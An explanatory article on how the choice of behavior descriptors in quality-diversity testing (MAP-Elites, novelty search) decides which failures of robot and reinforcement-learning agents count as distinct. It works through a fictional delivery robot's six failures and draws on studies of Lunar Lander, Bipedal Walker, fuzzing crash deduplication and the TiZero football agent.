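# Behavior descriptors: how the choice of archive axes decides which agent failures count as distinct

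## What is a behavior descriptor, and how does a failure archive use it?

A behavior descriptor is a function that gives each test of an automated agent a short list of numbers or categories. Some test methods look for many different failures of an agent instead of the single worst one, and they use this list to decide where each test belongs in an archive. The archive has one place for each distinct list, so two tests can both stay only if their lists differ. The tester chooses the function, normally before the search begins, and that choice determines which failures count as different.

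### A delivery robot and six of its failures

Suppose a robot carries parcels through the corridors of an office building, and its makers test it in simulation. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions, usually a trained neural network that takes in camera images and distance readings and outputs wheel speeds. The policy stays fixed during testing. A scenario is one setting of everything the tester controls before the robot starts to move, such as the width of the corridor, the positions of the doors and the routes people walk. An episode is one simulated run, and its trajectory is the full record of states and actions in that run. A test oracle is the rule that determines whether an episode is a pass or a failure. This robot's oracle might count an episode as a failure if the robot hits something or misses its delivery deadline.

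A pass/fail verdict alone can't guide a search toward failures, because it doesn't show which passing episodes came closer to failing. Testers therefore add a failure score, which measures how bad an episode was, and the search maximizes it. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tested policies that had learned from rewards and penalties, and they took a low total reward as the sign of a bad episode. The score and the verdict usually agree, but they can differ. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that low rewards often go together with failures, but also cites work in which an agent succeeded at a difficult task and failed an easier one. Mazouni and colleagues store the verdict with the score for this reason. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent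 Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) instead define a failure as a trajectory whose score passes a threshold, so the score and the verdict cannot disagree.

Here are six fictional failures of the delivery robot.

| Episode | Corridor width (m) | Impact speed (m/s) | Failure score | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 | late braking |
| E2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | misread glass door |
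| E3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | late braking |
| E4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | misread glass door |
| E5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | endless loop |
| E6 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.3 | endless loop |

In late braking, the policy starts to brake too close to an obstacle. In the glass-door cases, it mistakes a closed glass door for an open passage. In the endless loop, the robot circles until the deadline passes, and since it hits nothing, its impact speed is 0. The failure score measures lost reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Reward depends on more than the force of a crash, so the fastest impact, E3, does not have the highest score.

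The last column gives the cause, which is the defect in the policy that produces a failure. Many failures can share one cause. The simulator supplies widths, speeds and scores automatically, but a person has to replay the episode and track down the defect, so the cause column is blank during the search.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, traced two failure scenarios that had little in common to a single defect. They were testing a robot arm that guesses which bottle its user wants and helps to steer toward it. In one scenario, the user's joystick input strayed far from the direct path. In the other, the input was nearly perfect, but one bottle stood closely behind the other. Both times the arm got stuck at the wrong bottle. The code contained a cost term that dropped sharply near each bottle, which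 made the arm overconfident that the user wanted whichever bottle it was passing, and the simulated user's commands were too weak near that point to pull it away. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the term, the arm reached the right bottle in both scenarios.

### Why a search for the worst case returns near-copies

Black-box testing observes only an agent's inputs and outputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides it into three problems: finding one failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification is enough for a tester who only wants to know whether the agent can fail, but it is a poor way to survey the agent's defects. Delecki and colleagues point out that falsification methods tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, and *Diffusion-Based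 Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes the same drawback.

The reason is that an optimizer tries some scenarios, keeps the ones with the highest scores, and then tries others similar to them. Failures tend to be close to other failures. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019), which covers a family of methods for spreading test inputs apart, reports that many researchers independently found failure-causing inputs clustered in contiguous regions, often blocks or strips, though isolated points occur too. Suppose the search has found E2, the glass door in a corridor 1.0 m wide. The same door in a corridor of 0.99 m or 1.01 m will very probably produce the same crash, with a score close to 0.9. Late braking in E3 scores only 0.7, so the optimizer favors the near-copies of E2. After a thousand simulations, the tester may have a long list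 of high-scoring failures that are all versions of E2. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of models that describe the inside of a car, where two failing scenes may differ only in a slight turn of a piece of luggage.

The worst case can also be uninformative. Fontaine and Nikolaidis observe that, for the robot arm, it would be a user who steadily pushes the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find and unlikely to happen. They wanted to know how noisy the input can get before the assistance fails, and how far apart the bottles have to be. Answering these questions requires results at many values of noise and distance.

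Testers who spread their tests out assume that faults sit in contiguous regions, so similar tests trigger the same fault. *Visualizing test diversity to support test optimisation* (2018) states this assumption explicitly. It justifies treating near-copies as redundant, but not concluding that two failures far apart have different causes. In the example of the arm and the bottles, failures that are far apart share a cause.

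### The worst scenario for every descriptor value

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of high-scoring solutions that differ from one another in their descriptors. Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, describe automated failure discovery as a problem of this type, in which the object is to expose distinct ways of failing. Write f(x) for the failure score of scenario x, b(x) for its descriptor, and B for the set of possible descriptor values. The goal, adapted from Mazouni and colleagues so that a high score means a bad episode, is then:

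For every b in B: elite(b) = arg max f(x), over all scenarios x with b(x) = b.

For each descriptor value, the search should find the scenario with the highest failure score among those with that value. If b is the width of the corridor, the tester wants the worst scenario at 0.9 m, the worst at 1.0 m, and so on up to the widest corridor in the building.

Width is continuous, so no finite collection can meet this goal exactly. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, describes the usual way out: the algorithm divides the descriptor space into M cells and looks for one good scenario per cell. It then maximizes the sum of the scores over all cells:

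J = Σ f(xᵢ), for i = 1 … M, where an empty cell adds 0.

The archive is the collection of scenarios that the search returns. A cell is one compartment of the archive, and its elite is the highest-scoring scenario in it. Some archives have no grid. Coverage is the number or share of cells that the search has filled. The sum J is the QD-score, which rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a worse failure for an old one.

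Corridor width is a scenario descriptor, because the tester can compute it from the scenario alone, before the robot moves. Impact speed is an outcome descriptor: it comes from the trajectory, after the robot has acted. A learned descriptor comes from a trained model instead of a formula that the tester wrote. One archive can mix these kinds. Nikolaidis gives the example of a kitchen robot that puts pots back on the stove. One axis is the distance between pot and stove, and the other is how rational the simulated user's conduct turned out to be. A distracted user forgets to pour out the boiling water, the arm stretches toward a distant stove, exceeds its torque limits and drops the pot. The scenario goes into the cell for low rationality and long distance. (The literature has several names for such axes, among them "measures", "features" and "behavior characterizations".)

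Quality-diversity search assumes that all parts of the descriptor space are equally important, as Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) state in *Quality Diversity*. An archive therefore doesn't estimate risk. A situation that the delivery robot meets once in ten years gets one cell, the same as a situation it meets every morning.

### MAP-Elites step by step

The method comes from evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions through random variation and selection. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, which rewards candidates only for how far their descriptors are from earlier ones and ignores their scores. As *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) describes it, a candidate's novelty is its average distance to its nearest neighbors in an archive, and the candidate joins the archive if that distance exceeds a threshold. In 2011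 Lehman and Stanley made quality count again, but let candidates compete only with others of similar behavior. Mouret and Clune then simplified the idea to a fixed grid that holds one candidate per cell. Their paper, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), gave the first detailed account of this algorithm, MAP-Elites, which an earlier paper had used and briefly described. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still calls MAP-Elites the canonical algorithm of the field.

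For the delivery robot, the algorithm starts with an empty grid, simulates a batch of random scenarios, and files them in the grid. It then repeats six steps until it has run the allotted number of simulations.

1. Select: it picks one filled cell at random, with equal chances for all, and copies the elite in it.
2. Mutate: it changes the copy a little, say from a corridor of 1.00 m to one of 1.04 m, with the door half a meter further along.
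3. Simulate: the policy drives the robot through the new scenario while the simulator records the trajectory.
4. Describe: it computes the failure score and the descriptor, and the descriptor determines the cell.
5. Compare: it looks up the present occupant of that cell and compares the two scores.
6. Replace or discard: if the cell is empty or the new scenario scores higher, the new scenario moves in and any old occupant drops out. Otherwise the algorithm discards the new one.

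Each new failure competes only with the failure already in its cell, so near-copies can't take over the archive. A mutant of E2 can replace E2, but not a failure in another cell, however low that failure scores.

The even-handed selection in step 1 also matters for coverage. Calamita and colleagues replaced it with a preference for high-scoring parents in a gridless relative of MAP-Elites, which they tested on a simulated walking task called Omnidirectional Ant. A moderate preference made no difference, but a strong one cut coverage from nearly all of the descriptor space to about half and hardly changed the best score.

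Searching with a shared archive is more efficient than running a separate search for each cell, because mutating the elite of one cell often produces a good candidate for another. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of their elites and found that most had a parent from a nearby cell, although whole lineages spanned distant parts of the grid. Fontaine and Nikolaidis cite earlier studies in which variants of MAP-Elites outperformed separate searches for each cell with the same total budget.

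In their own experiment, they had each method generate 10,000 scenarios for the robot arm on each of three pairs of axes, and averaged the results over five trials. MAP-Elites filled 57 to 63 percent of the cells. CMA-ES, a strong optimizer that looks for a single optimum, filled 25 to 39 percent, and random sampling filled 22 to 48 percent. The comparison somewhat favors MAP-Elites, because it is designed to cover these axes and the other two methods don't use them. The results do confirm that a worst-case search stays in a small part of the space. Random sampling filled fewer cells than MAP-Elites because the distances between randomly placed bottles cluster around the average, so scenarios with very small or very large distances rarely come up.

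No method filled every cell. Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons for an empty cell: no solution with that descriptor exists, or the search failed to find one. The archive looks the same in both cases. If the cell for 0.4 m corridors is empty, the robot may simply not fit, but an empty cell for 1.5 m corridors is a reason to search more.

### From finding policies to testing one

Mouret and Clune presented MAP-Elites as a design tool that could find, for example, the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. Roboticists used it to find policies. Cully and Demiris recount an early application in which it collected many gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by how the robot used its legs, so that the robot could switch to another gait after damage.

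In testing, the policy is fixed and the search evolves scenarios. A mutation moves a wall, for example, rather than changing a network's weights, and each cell keeps the run with the lowest reward instead of the highest. Fontaine and Nikolaidis applied this approach in 2020 to algorithms that share control with a human. Mazouni and colleagues, who describe their work as the first to recast policy testing as a quality-diversity problem, applied it to reinforcement learning policies. A starting position or a corridor width has no behavior of its own, so they use the descriptor to characterize what the fixed policy does when it starts from that scenario. Testers can therefore borrow descriptors that roboticists devised for finding policies.

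MAP-Elites keeps only the best entry in each cell. This does little harm when the entries are gaits, because a discarded gait is just a slower one that uses the legs in the same way. But a discarded failure may come from a different defect than the one kept.

In the procedure of Mazouni and colleagues, scenarios compete for a cell on score alone, and the tester uses the oracle's pass-or-fail verdicts only to filter the finished archive. A filled cell can therefore hold an episode that passed. A slow but successful delivery can even keep a real failure out of the archive if it has the better score. Mazouni and colleagues count cells with at least one failure separately from filled cells.

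Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with novelty search and random testing on three standard simulated tasks, with 5,000 tests per run and ten repetitions. MAP-Elites found up to 206 percent more failures than random testing on a lunar lander, about 30 percent more on a two-legged walker and up to 12 percent more on a taxi game. Novelty search beat MAP-Elites on the walker, finding 56 percent more failures than random testing, but found 23 percent fewer on the taxi game. They conclude that a search without a score is too unstable to recommend. These figures count distinct failing scenarios, and the experiment did not determine how many defects caused them.

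### The six failures in an archive with one axis

Suppose the tester of the delivery robot files episodes by corridor width, with a border at 1.2 m, so the archive has two cells, narrow and wide. Suppose also that the search produces the six episodes in the order the table lists them.

E1, at 0.9 m, fills the empty narrow cell. E2 belongs in the same cell and replaces E1 because it scores 0.9 against E1's 0.6. E3, at 1.8 m, fills the empty wide cell with a score of 0.7. The algorithm discards E4 (0.5) and E6 (0.3), which score lower than E3 in the wide cell, and E5 (0.4), which scores lower than E2 in the narrow cell.

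The archive now consists of E2 and E3. Coverage is two cells out of two, and the QD-score is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. Any other order of arrival would have left the same two elites, but it could have changed a real search. If E5 had come first, the algorithm could have mutated it until a stronger failure replaced it.

Losing E1 and E4 does little harm, because late braking survives in E3 and the misread door in E2. But a tester who sees only the archive might conclude that glass doors are a problem in narrow corridors and late braking a problem in wide ones, although the table shows both defects at both widths. The endless loop is missing from the archive entirely. It occurred at both widths, but a crash scored higher each time. If the axis had separated episodes with an impact from episodes without one, the loop would not have had to compete with crashes. More simulations will bring it back only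 if they find a loop with a much higher score, above 0.9 for the narrow cell or above 0.7 for the wide one.

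## How do the axes make failures look distinct, merged or absent?

A descriptor and the borders of its cells divide all failures into groups, and the archive keeps one failure from each group. The same failures can also be grouped by the defect in the policy that caused them, with all crashes from late braking in one group and all crashes into misread glass doors in another. Ideally the two groupings would match, and each filled cell would represent one defect. But the tester has to choose the axes before anyone knows what the defects are, so the groupings would match perfectly only by luck.

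### Three ways to miscount causes

Splitting means that one cause fills several cells with elites, so a tester who counts cells counts the same defect several times. Merging means that failures from several causes share a cell, which can keep only one of those failures. Loss means that a cause produces failures in one or more cells but has no elite in any of them.

S(k, c) is the highest score that any failure from cause k reaches in cell c. The archive keeps a failure from cause k if S(k, c) is the top score in at least one cell, and otherwise loses the cause. A cause that produces failures all over the descriptor space has many chances at a top score, and one that produces severe failures gets the top score in most of the cells where it occurs. The causes most likely to be lost are those whose failures are mild and occur only in cells where other causes produce worse ones. The delivery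 robot's endless loop was in this position in the archive organized by corridor width.

A cause can also be missing from the archive because the search never triggered it. This looks the same in the archive as a failure that the search found but the archive discarded. A tester who logged every episode can recover a discarded failure by re-sorting the log under other axes, but only more or different simulations can reveal a defect the search never triggered.

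### The robot's six failures on other axes

Filing by corridor width left two elites, the glass-door crash E2 and the late-braking crash E3. The tester could instead file the same six episodes by impact speed, using three cells: no impact, below 1 m/s, and 1 m/s or more.

E5 and E6, the two endless loops, share the no-impact cell, and the archive keeps E5 because it scores 0.4 against E6's 0.3. E4, the slow glass-door crash, is alone in the middle cell. E1, E2 and E3 all fall into the fast cell, where E2 has the highest score, 0.9. The archive now consists of E2, E4 and E5. It includes an endless loop again but no longer includes late braking, because both late-braking crashes, E1 and E3, were fast and scored lower than E2.

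The tester would count three distinct failures, which matches the robot's three defects only by accident. The misread glass door fills two cells and late braking fills none, so the double count offsets the missed defect.

Now suppose the tester uses both axes together, which gives six cells:

| Corridor | No impact | Below 1 m/s | 1 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (below 1.2 m) | E5, endless loop | empty | E2, misread glass door |
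| Wide (1.2 m or more) | E6, endless loop | E4, misread glass door | E3, late braking |

Five cells have an elite, and all three causes remain in the archive. The endless loop and the glass door each appear twice. The only remaining merge is in the narrow corridor at high speed, where E2 replaces the late-braking crash E1. This loses no cause, because the archive still has E3, another late-braking crash.

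The same six episodes count as two, three or five "distinct" failures, depending on the axes. The QD-score is 1.6 with width as the axis, 1.8 with speed and 2.8 with both, even though the policy, scenarios and individual scores don't change.

### What an additional axis changes

Adding an axis divides every existing cell into smaller ones. This can separate two failures that shared a cell, but it can't bring together two that were in different cells. Adding an axis therefore never increases merging or reduces splitting.

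For a fixed set of episodes, adding an axis never removes a cause from the archive. An elite has the highest score in its old cell, so it also has the highest score in whichever part of that cell it lands in. In the robot's case, the joint archive keeps the elites by width (E2 and E3) and the elites by speed (E2, E4 and E5). Replacing one axis with another, however, can remove a cause. Switching from width to speed brought back the endless loop but lost late braking.

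A fresh search offers no guarantee either. The same number of simulations has to cover more cells, and the search picks different elites to mutate, so it will produce different episodes. Adding an axis can also spread one defect over many cells. Suppose the tester adds floor color as an axis, with ten colors, and floor color makes no difference to the policy. Each defect could then fill up to ten times as many cells, even though the archive contains no new defects.

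### A measured case from ordinary software

Such groups are easier to check against real causes in ordinary software, because programmers fix bugs and record the fixes. Fuzzing tools feed a program large numbers of generated inputs until it crashes. This produces far more crashes than anyone can inspect, so the tools group them automatically, often by stack hash. A program's call stack lists the functions that were active when it crashed, and the tool computes a short code, the stack hash, from the N most recent entries. Crashes with the same code count as one.

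*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) illustrates the choice of N, the number of functions included in a crash's hash. In its example, a function called "format" damages some text and passes it to "prepare", which passes it to "output", where the program crashes. Two other functions, f and g, can each call "format". With N = 3, crashes that began in f and g correctly get the same hash, because the bug is in "format" both times. With N = 5, the hash includes f or g, so one bug is counted as two. With N = 2, the hash covers only "prepare" and "output", so crashes caused by any other function that damages the text before passing it to "prepare" would also get the same hash. A longer key reduces merging but increases splitting, as an additional axis does. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) reports that some tools compute both a coarse and a fine hash for every crash, because neither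 works well all the time.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* also measured the size of the errors on cxxfilt, a utility that decodes names in compiled C++ programs. The experiment ran 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version on each of 812 later versions. If a repair stopped an input from crashing the program, the input counted as a case of the bug that the repair had fixed. Nine bugs accounted for almost all the inputs. Stack hashes with N = 3 divided them into 595 groups, about 66 per bug. The popular fuzzer AFL uses a finer criterion, which treats a crash as unique if its path through the program differs in certain ways from the paths of earlier crashes. That criterion produced 57,044 unique crashes, more than 6,000 per bug.

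Stack hashing also merged bugs. About 16 percent of the hashes covered inputs from more than one bug. One bug, which only two inputs triggered, had no hash of its own, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have discarded it. A single sorting key can therefore make one failure look like several, merge different failures and hide others.

The errors also distorted a comparison between tools. A variant called AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs, and the difference in bugs just missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). These figures come from one program, and the paper leaves open whether others behave the same way. A neural network policy is also harder to check this way, because it has no history of separate repairs and retraining it can change many behaviors at once.

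### A lander, a walker and a taxi

Mazouni and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how descriptors affect policy testing. For each of their three tasks, they chose a pair of outcome descriptors:

| Task | What the search varies | What counts as a failure | Axes of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | The initial force on a spacecraft | It crashes or leaves the screen | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground |
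| Bipedal Walker | The obstacles in front of a two-legged robot | Its body touches the ground | Distance to the goal and angle of the body, both averaged over the episode |
| Taxi | The positions of taxi, passenger and destination on a map | An illegal action or a collision with a wall | Number of actions until pick-up, and from pick-up to drop-off |

Each archive was a grid of 50 by 50 cells, so the 5,000 tests in each run averaged two per cell. Mazouni and colleagues fixed all chance effects in the simulations, so each scenario had exactly one trajectory and one place in the grid. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, lifted this restriction.

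Besides MAP-Elites, novelty search and random testing, the 2024 comparison included MDPFuzz, an earlier tool that mutates starting situations and favors those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. Random testing and MDPFuzz don't use descriptors, but the results of all four methods went into the same grids for counting. Mazouni and colleagues then took three measurements. They counted the distinct failing scenarios, they counted the cells with at least one failure, and they computed how far apart the final states of the failing episodes were, as the average distance from each one to its three nearest neighbors. Relative to random testing, the results were:

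| Task | Method | Failing scenarios | Cells with a failure | Spread of final failure states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | MAP-Elites | up to +206% | +189% | up to −30% |
| | Novelty search | up to +152% | +138% | up to −30% |
| | MDPFuzz | about equal | about equal | about +10% |
| Bipedal Walker | MAP-Elites | +30% | about equal | about equal |
| | Novelty search | +56% | about equal | about equal |
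| | MDPFuzz | +17% | about equal | about equal |
| Taxi | MAP-Elites | up to +12% | about equal | higher but unstable |
| | Novelty search | −23% | about equal | higher but unstable |
| | MDPFuzz | −27% | about equal | up to +50% |

More failures did not reliably mean more kinds of failure. On Bipedal Walker, the additional failures from MAP-Elites filled no additional cells, so they were repeats according to these axes. On Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but the final states of those failures were much farther apart than those from random testing.

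MDPFuzz may have been a weak baseline. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that its settings suited Bipedal Walker better than Lunar Lander. A separate replication, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024), found that in most cases MDPFuzz did better without the statistical model that steers it toward unfamiliar sequences.

The test budget also affects how methods compare. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reran the quality-diversity method on Bipedal Walker and gave every method 12 hours instead of a fixed number of tests. About 5.6 percent of the quality-diversity method's tests ended in a confirmed crash, compared with 1.8 percent for random testing. But random testing ran more than three times as many tests in the same time, so it found slightly more crashes (8,026 against 7,330).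 An updated version of MDPFuzz found 11,945.

### Why the lander's failures looked both more and less diverse

In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites nearly tripled the number of cells with a failure, but the final states of those failures moved closer together.

Mazouni and colleagues' explanation depends on when the behavior is measured. The axes record the spacecraft's position and speed at its first contact with the ground, which is not always the end of the episode. If the craft touches down beside the landing pad, the policy still has to bring it safely over to the pad. MAP-Elites and novelty search apparently found many scenarios in which the craft touched down at different places and speeds but later hit the same edge of the terrain. These failures look diverse when measured at first contact, even though their final states are nearly identical.

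Whether this is splitting depends on the defect. If the policy lands acceptably in all these episodes and then mishandles the move to the pad, one defect fills many cells, and much of the 189 percent is repetition. If the policy instead makes different mistakes on the way down, each of which leaves the craft in trouble, and the terrain happens to bring them all to the same end, the cells correctly separate failures that the final states merge.

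Mazouni and colleagues lean toward the second view. They argue that the final states alone would not have covered the policy's diverse faults, so the descriptors help. The measurements fit both views equally well, because the study did not trace any failure to its cause. To find out, someone would have to check elites from distant cells for a common defect, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis did for their robot arm. It would take less work to start by storing the crash location with every elite, even if it isn't an axis. The tester could then see at once that many cells end at the same edge.

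### Four pairs of axes for the same walker

For Bipedal Walker, Mazouni and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more pairs of descriptors. Earlier researchers had hand-designed descriptors for this task, including the force at the joints, the angle and speed of the hips, and how often both feet were off the ground. Like distance and body angle, each is an average over the whole episode.

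The number of failures that random testing finds doesn't depend on the axes, so it can serve as a baseline. MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing with every pair of axes, from 30 percent more with distance and body angle to 11.5 percent more with the least favorable pair. The choice of axes affected novelty search much more. It found 56 percent more failures than random testing with distance and body angle, about 90 percent more with another pair, and about 20 percent fewer with a third.

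The axes therefore sort the failures a search has found and also influence which ones it finds, because a scenario has to enter the archive before the search can mutate it. In MAP-Elites the failure score also influences what enters the archive, whereas novelty search uses only the descriptors. Novelty search finds many falls if unusual values on the axes happen to coincide with falls; otherwise it uses its tests on walks that are unusual but successful.

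The methods differed little in diversity. MAP-Elites filled about 8 percent more cells than random testing with two of the pairs and about the same number with the other two. With every pair, the methods filled similar numbers of cells with failures, except MDPFuzz, which filled about 10 percent fewer on average. The spread of the final failure states was within 11 percent of that for random testing and showed no clear trend.

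Mazouni and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen pair can considerably raise the number of failures found and that the other pairs were still competitive. This is fair for MAP-Elites, which beat random testing even with its worst pair, but too generous for novelty search, which did worse with one pair than with no guidance. All four pairs came from the same list of sensible measurements of a walking body. The experiment shows that a tester can choose among good descriptors without much risk, at least with MAP-Elites, but it can't show how much a bad descriptor would hurt the search because it didn't include one.

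### Why cell counts from different axes don't compare

The number of filled cells depends on how the axes divide the failures as well as on how many defects the search has exposed, so the pair of axes that fills the most cells isn't necessarily the best choice.

Suppose two searches test the delivery robot. Search A finds only the two endless loops, E5 and E6. Search B finds only the glass-door crash, E2, and the loop E5. If the axis is corridor width, A fills two cells and B fills one. If the axis is impact speed, A fills one cell and B fills two, so the ranking of the searches reverses. The speed counts happen to match the causes here, but they can also mislead. A search that found E2 and E4, which share a defect, would fill two speed cells, while a search that found E1 and E2, which have different defects, would fill only one.

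Two pairs of axes can each define a grid of 2,500 cells, but the walker may be able to reach most of the cells in one grid and only a corner of the other, because some combinations of values are physically impossible. The values on one pair may also vary widely within a single type of fall, while those on the other barely change. If the first pair yields 400 cells with failures and the second yields 300, the tester can't tell from those counts which pair exposed more defects. It is safer to compare two methods on the same axes, although one method may still lead because a single type of failure was split across many cells.

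Many researchers judge which failures are distinct without using the archive, by grouping failures by similarity after the search ends. *CAFD* (2026), a paper on faults in deep neural networks, explains why: a test set can produce many failures but expose only a few underlying faults. *Dynasto* (2026) searches for failures of automated driving systems and groups roughly 200 unique failures into about 12 patterns for each system. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) cluster the trajectories of failed episodes and count each cluster as one unique failure. They choose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the clusters separate, and accept a larger number only if it improves the score by at least 20 percent.

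Clustering has no fixed grid, but the tester still has to decide what to cluster. Kang and colleagues applied the 20 percent rule twice to the same crashes, first to the scenarios and then to the trajectories. For Bipedal Walker, averaged over five runs, four of their methods came out as follows:

| Method | Crashes | Clusters by scenario | Clusters by trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
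| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

The 7,330 crashes from the quality-diversity search fall into two kinds of failure when grouped by scenario and about sixteen when grouped by trajectory. SeqDivFuzz, a fuzzer that breaks off episodes resembling earlier ones, ranks first by scenario and last by trajectory, although its 8.0 varied widely from run to run. The quality-diversity search's scenario result of 2.0 is the lowest the procedure can give, because a silhouette score requires at least two clusters, so it may only mean that the scenarios showed no clear grouping. Kang and colleagues arrive at 7,330 by counting two crashes as different if either the starting state or the trajectory differs at all.

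Quality-diversity search found 16.4 trajectory clusters on this task, hardly more than the 15.8 from random testing, and Kang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods across their three tasks. This agrees with the 2024 result, in which MAP-Elites found more falls by the walker but did not find falls in more cells.

Trajectory clusters may come closer to causes than scenario clusters do, but the evidence is thin. Kang and colleagues examined four walker crashes, two from each of two clusters. In one cluster the robot lost support at low speed and fell forward, and in the other it failed to recover its balance and fell backward. They conclude that the clusters reflect different root causes "to some degree". But forward and backward falls are different outcomes, and one defect can produce failures that look quite different, as it did in the robot arm.

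A search can find many failures and still leave part of the scenario space unexplored. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* ran MAP-Elites with behavior-based descriptors on four tasks and measured how evenly 10,000 generated tests covered the possible starting states. MAP-Elites covered them less evenly than random testing on all four tasks. It found many failures, but it kept mutating the failing tests, so the new tests stayed close to them. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it missed a group of failures in which the cart starts at the far left and at rest. According to the paper, more tests would probably not have found them. The archive's cells described the agent's behavior, so a gap in the starting states might not have shown up as an empty cell.

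## What does an archive show when its axes are settings of the scenario?

An archive with the cart's starting position and speed as its axes would have had a cell for the Cart Pole failures that MAP-Elites missed, and the tester could have seen that the cell was empty. These axes are scenario descriptors because they depend only on the scenario.

When the axes are settings of the scenario, the tester knows which cell a scenario belongs to before simulating it, and can skip scenarios for a crowded cell or build one for an empty cell. Chance events in the simulator can change a scenario's failure score but not its cell, because a corridor 1.0 m wide has that width on every run, even if the delivery robot crashes on only some of them. The axes are also easy to read and reproduce. An engineer who sees high scores for narrow corridors can build one in a test hall, but can't tell which corridor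 to build from high scores at a certain impact speed.

A scenario also stays in the same cell when the policy changes. After retraining the robot, its makers can rerun every scenario in the archive and compare the old and new scores cell by cell. If the axis were impact speed, the same scenarios would land in different cells for the new policy.

A descriptor computed before the run contains no information about what the agent then does. Scenarios in one cell can lead to different mistakes, and the tester has to check separately whether scenarios in different cells lead to different mistakes.

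### Raw parameters and derived features

Some scenario descriptors are parameters that the tester sets directly, such as the width of a corridor or the x coordinate of a ball. Others are features that the tester derives from several parameters, such as the distance between two bottles on a table, which depends on four coordinates. In Nikolaidis's general formulation, an axis can be any function that turns the full list of scenario parameters into one number.

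When the axes are raw scenario parameters, the tester can fill every cell by entering the right values. Only the scores in the cells, and not the coverage, therefore give information about the agent.

A derived feature is often closer to what makes a task hard. For example, the robot arm in the bottle experiment should infer the user's choice less reliably when the bottles stand close together, wherever they are on the table. But the tester can only set a distance by choosing positions for the bottles, and random positions produce some distances far more often than others. An empty cell is often easy to explain, because the tester can work out which values are geometrically impossible, such as a distance smaller than the bottles' width allows.

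### Testing a football agent from every part of the pitch

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used raw parameters as archive axes to test TiZero, then the leading agent for the eleven-a-side game in the Google Research Football simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. It controls a team's ten outfield players, each making separate decisions, while the simulator controls the goalkeepers.

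In the MADRID method, a scenario is a starting position defined by the x and y coordinates of the ball and 20 outfield players, 42 numbers in all. Play continues until someone scores or 128 time steps have passed, compared with 3,000 time steps in a full game.

The failure score is regret, the difference between what the best possible policy would achieve in a scenario and what the tested policy achieves. For a starting position x:

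Regret(x) = V(optimal, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V(A, B) is the average result for policy A when it plays against policy B from position x. A game counts as +1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does. TiZero is the opponent in both terms, so regret measures how much better the best possible policy would do in TiZero's place. Regret is small in positions where even the best policy would lose.

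Nobody has the optimal policy for this game, so Samvelyan and colleagues replaced it with a reference policy R:

Estimated regret(x) = V(R, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

Samvelyan (2024) states in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the reference policy stands in for the optimal one. No reference policy can do better on average than the optimal policy, so the estimated regret can exceed the true regret only by chance. The estimate can be much lower, because TiZero and the reference policy may make the same mistakes.

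Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies. Of these, 48 were copies of TiZero saved earlier in its training, and the other three were the simulator's built-in easy, medium and hard bots. The archive's three axes were the ball's x position, its y position and the reference policy. The two position axes divided the pitch into 160 cells, so the archive had 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells.

The same shot in the football simulator can go in or miss by chance, so Samvelyan and colleagues averaged the regret over four repetitions. An estimated regret of 1 can mean that the reference policy scores where TiZero doesn't, or that TiZero concedes a goal where the reference policy doesn't. The maximum is 2, and one cell reached 1.75. Each repetition involves two short games, one with the reference policy and one with TiZero in its place. A value of 1.75 is possible only if seven of the eight games ended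 with a goal scored by the reference policy or conceded by TiZero, and the other ended without a goal.

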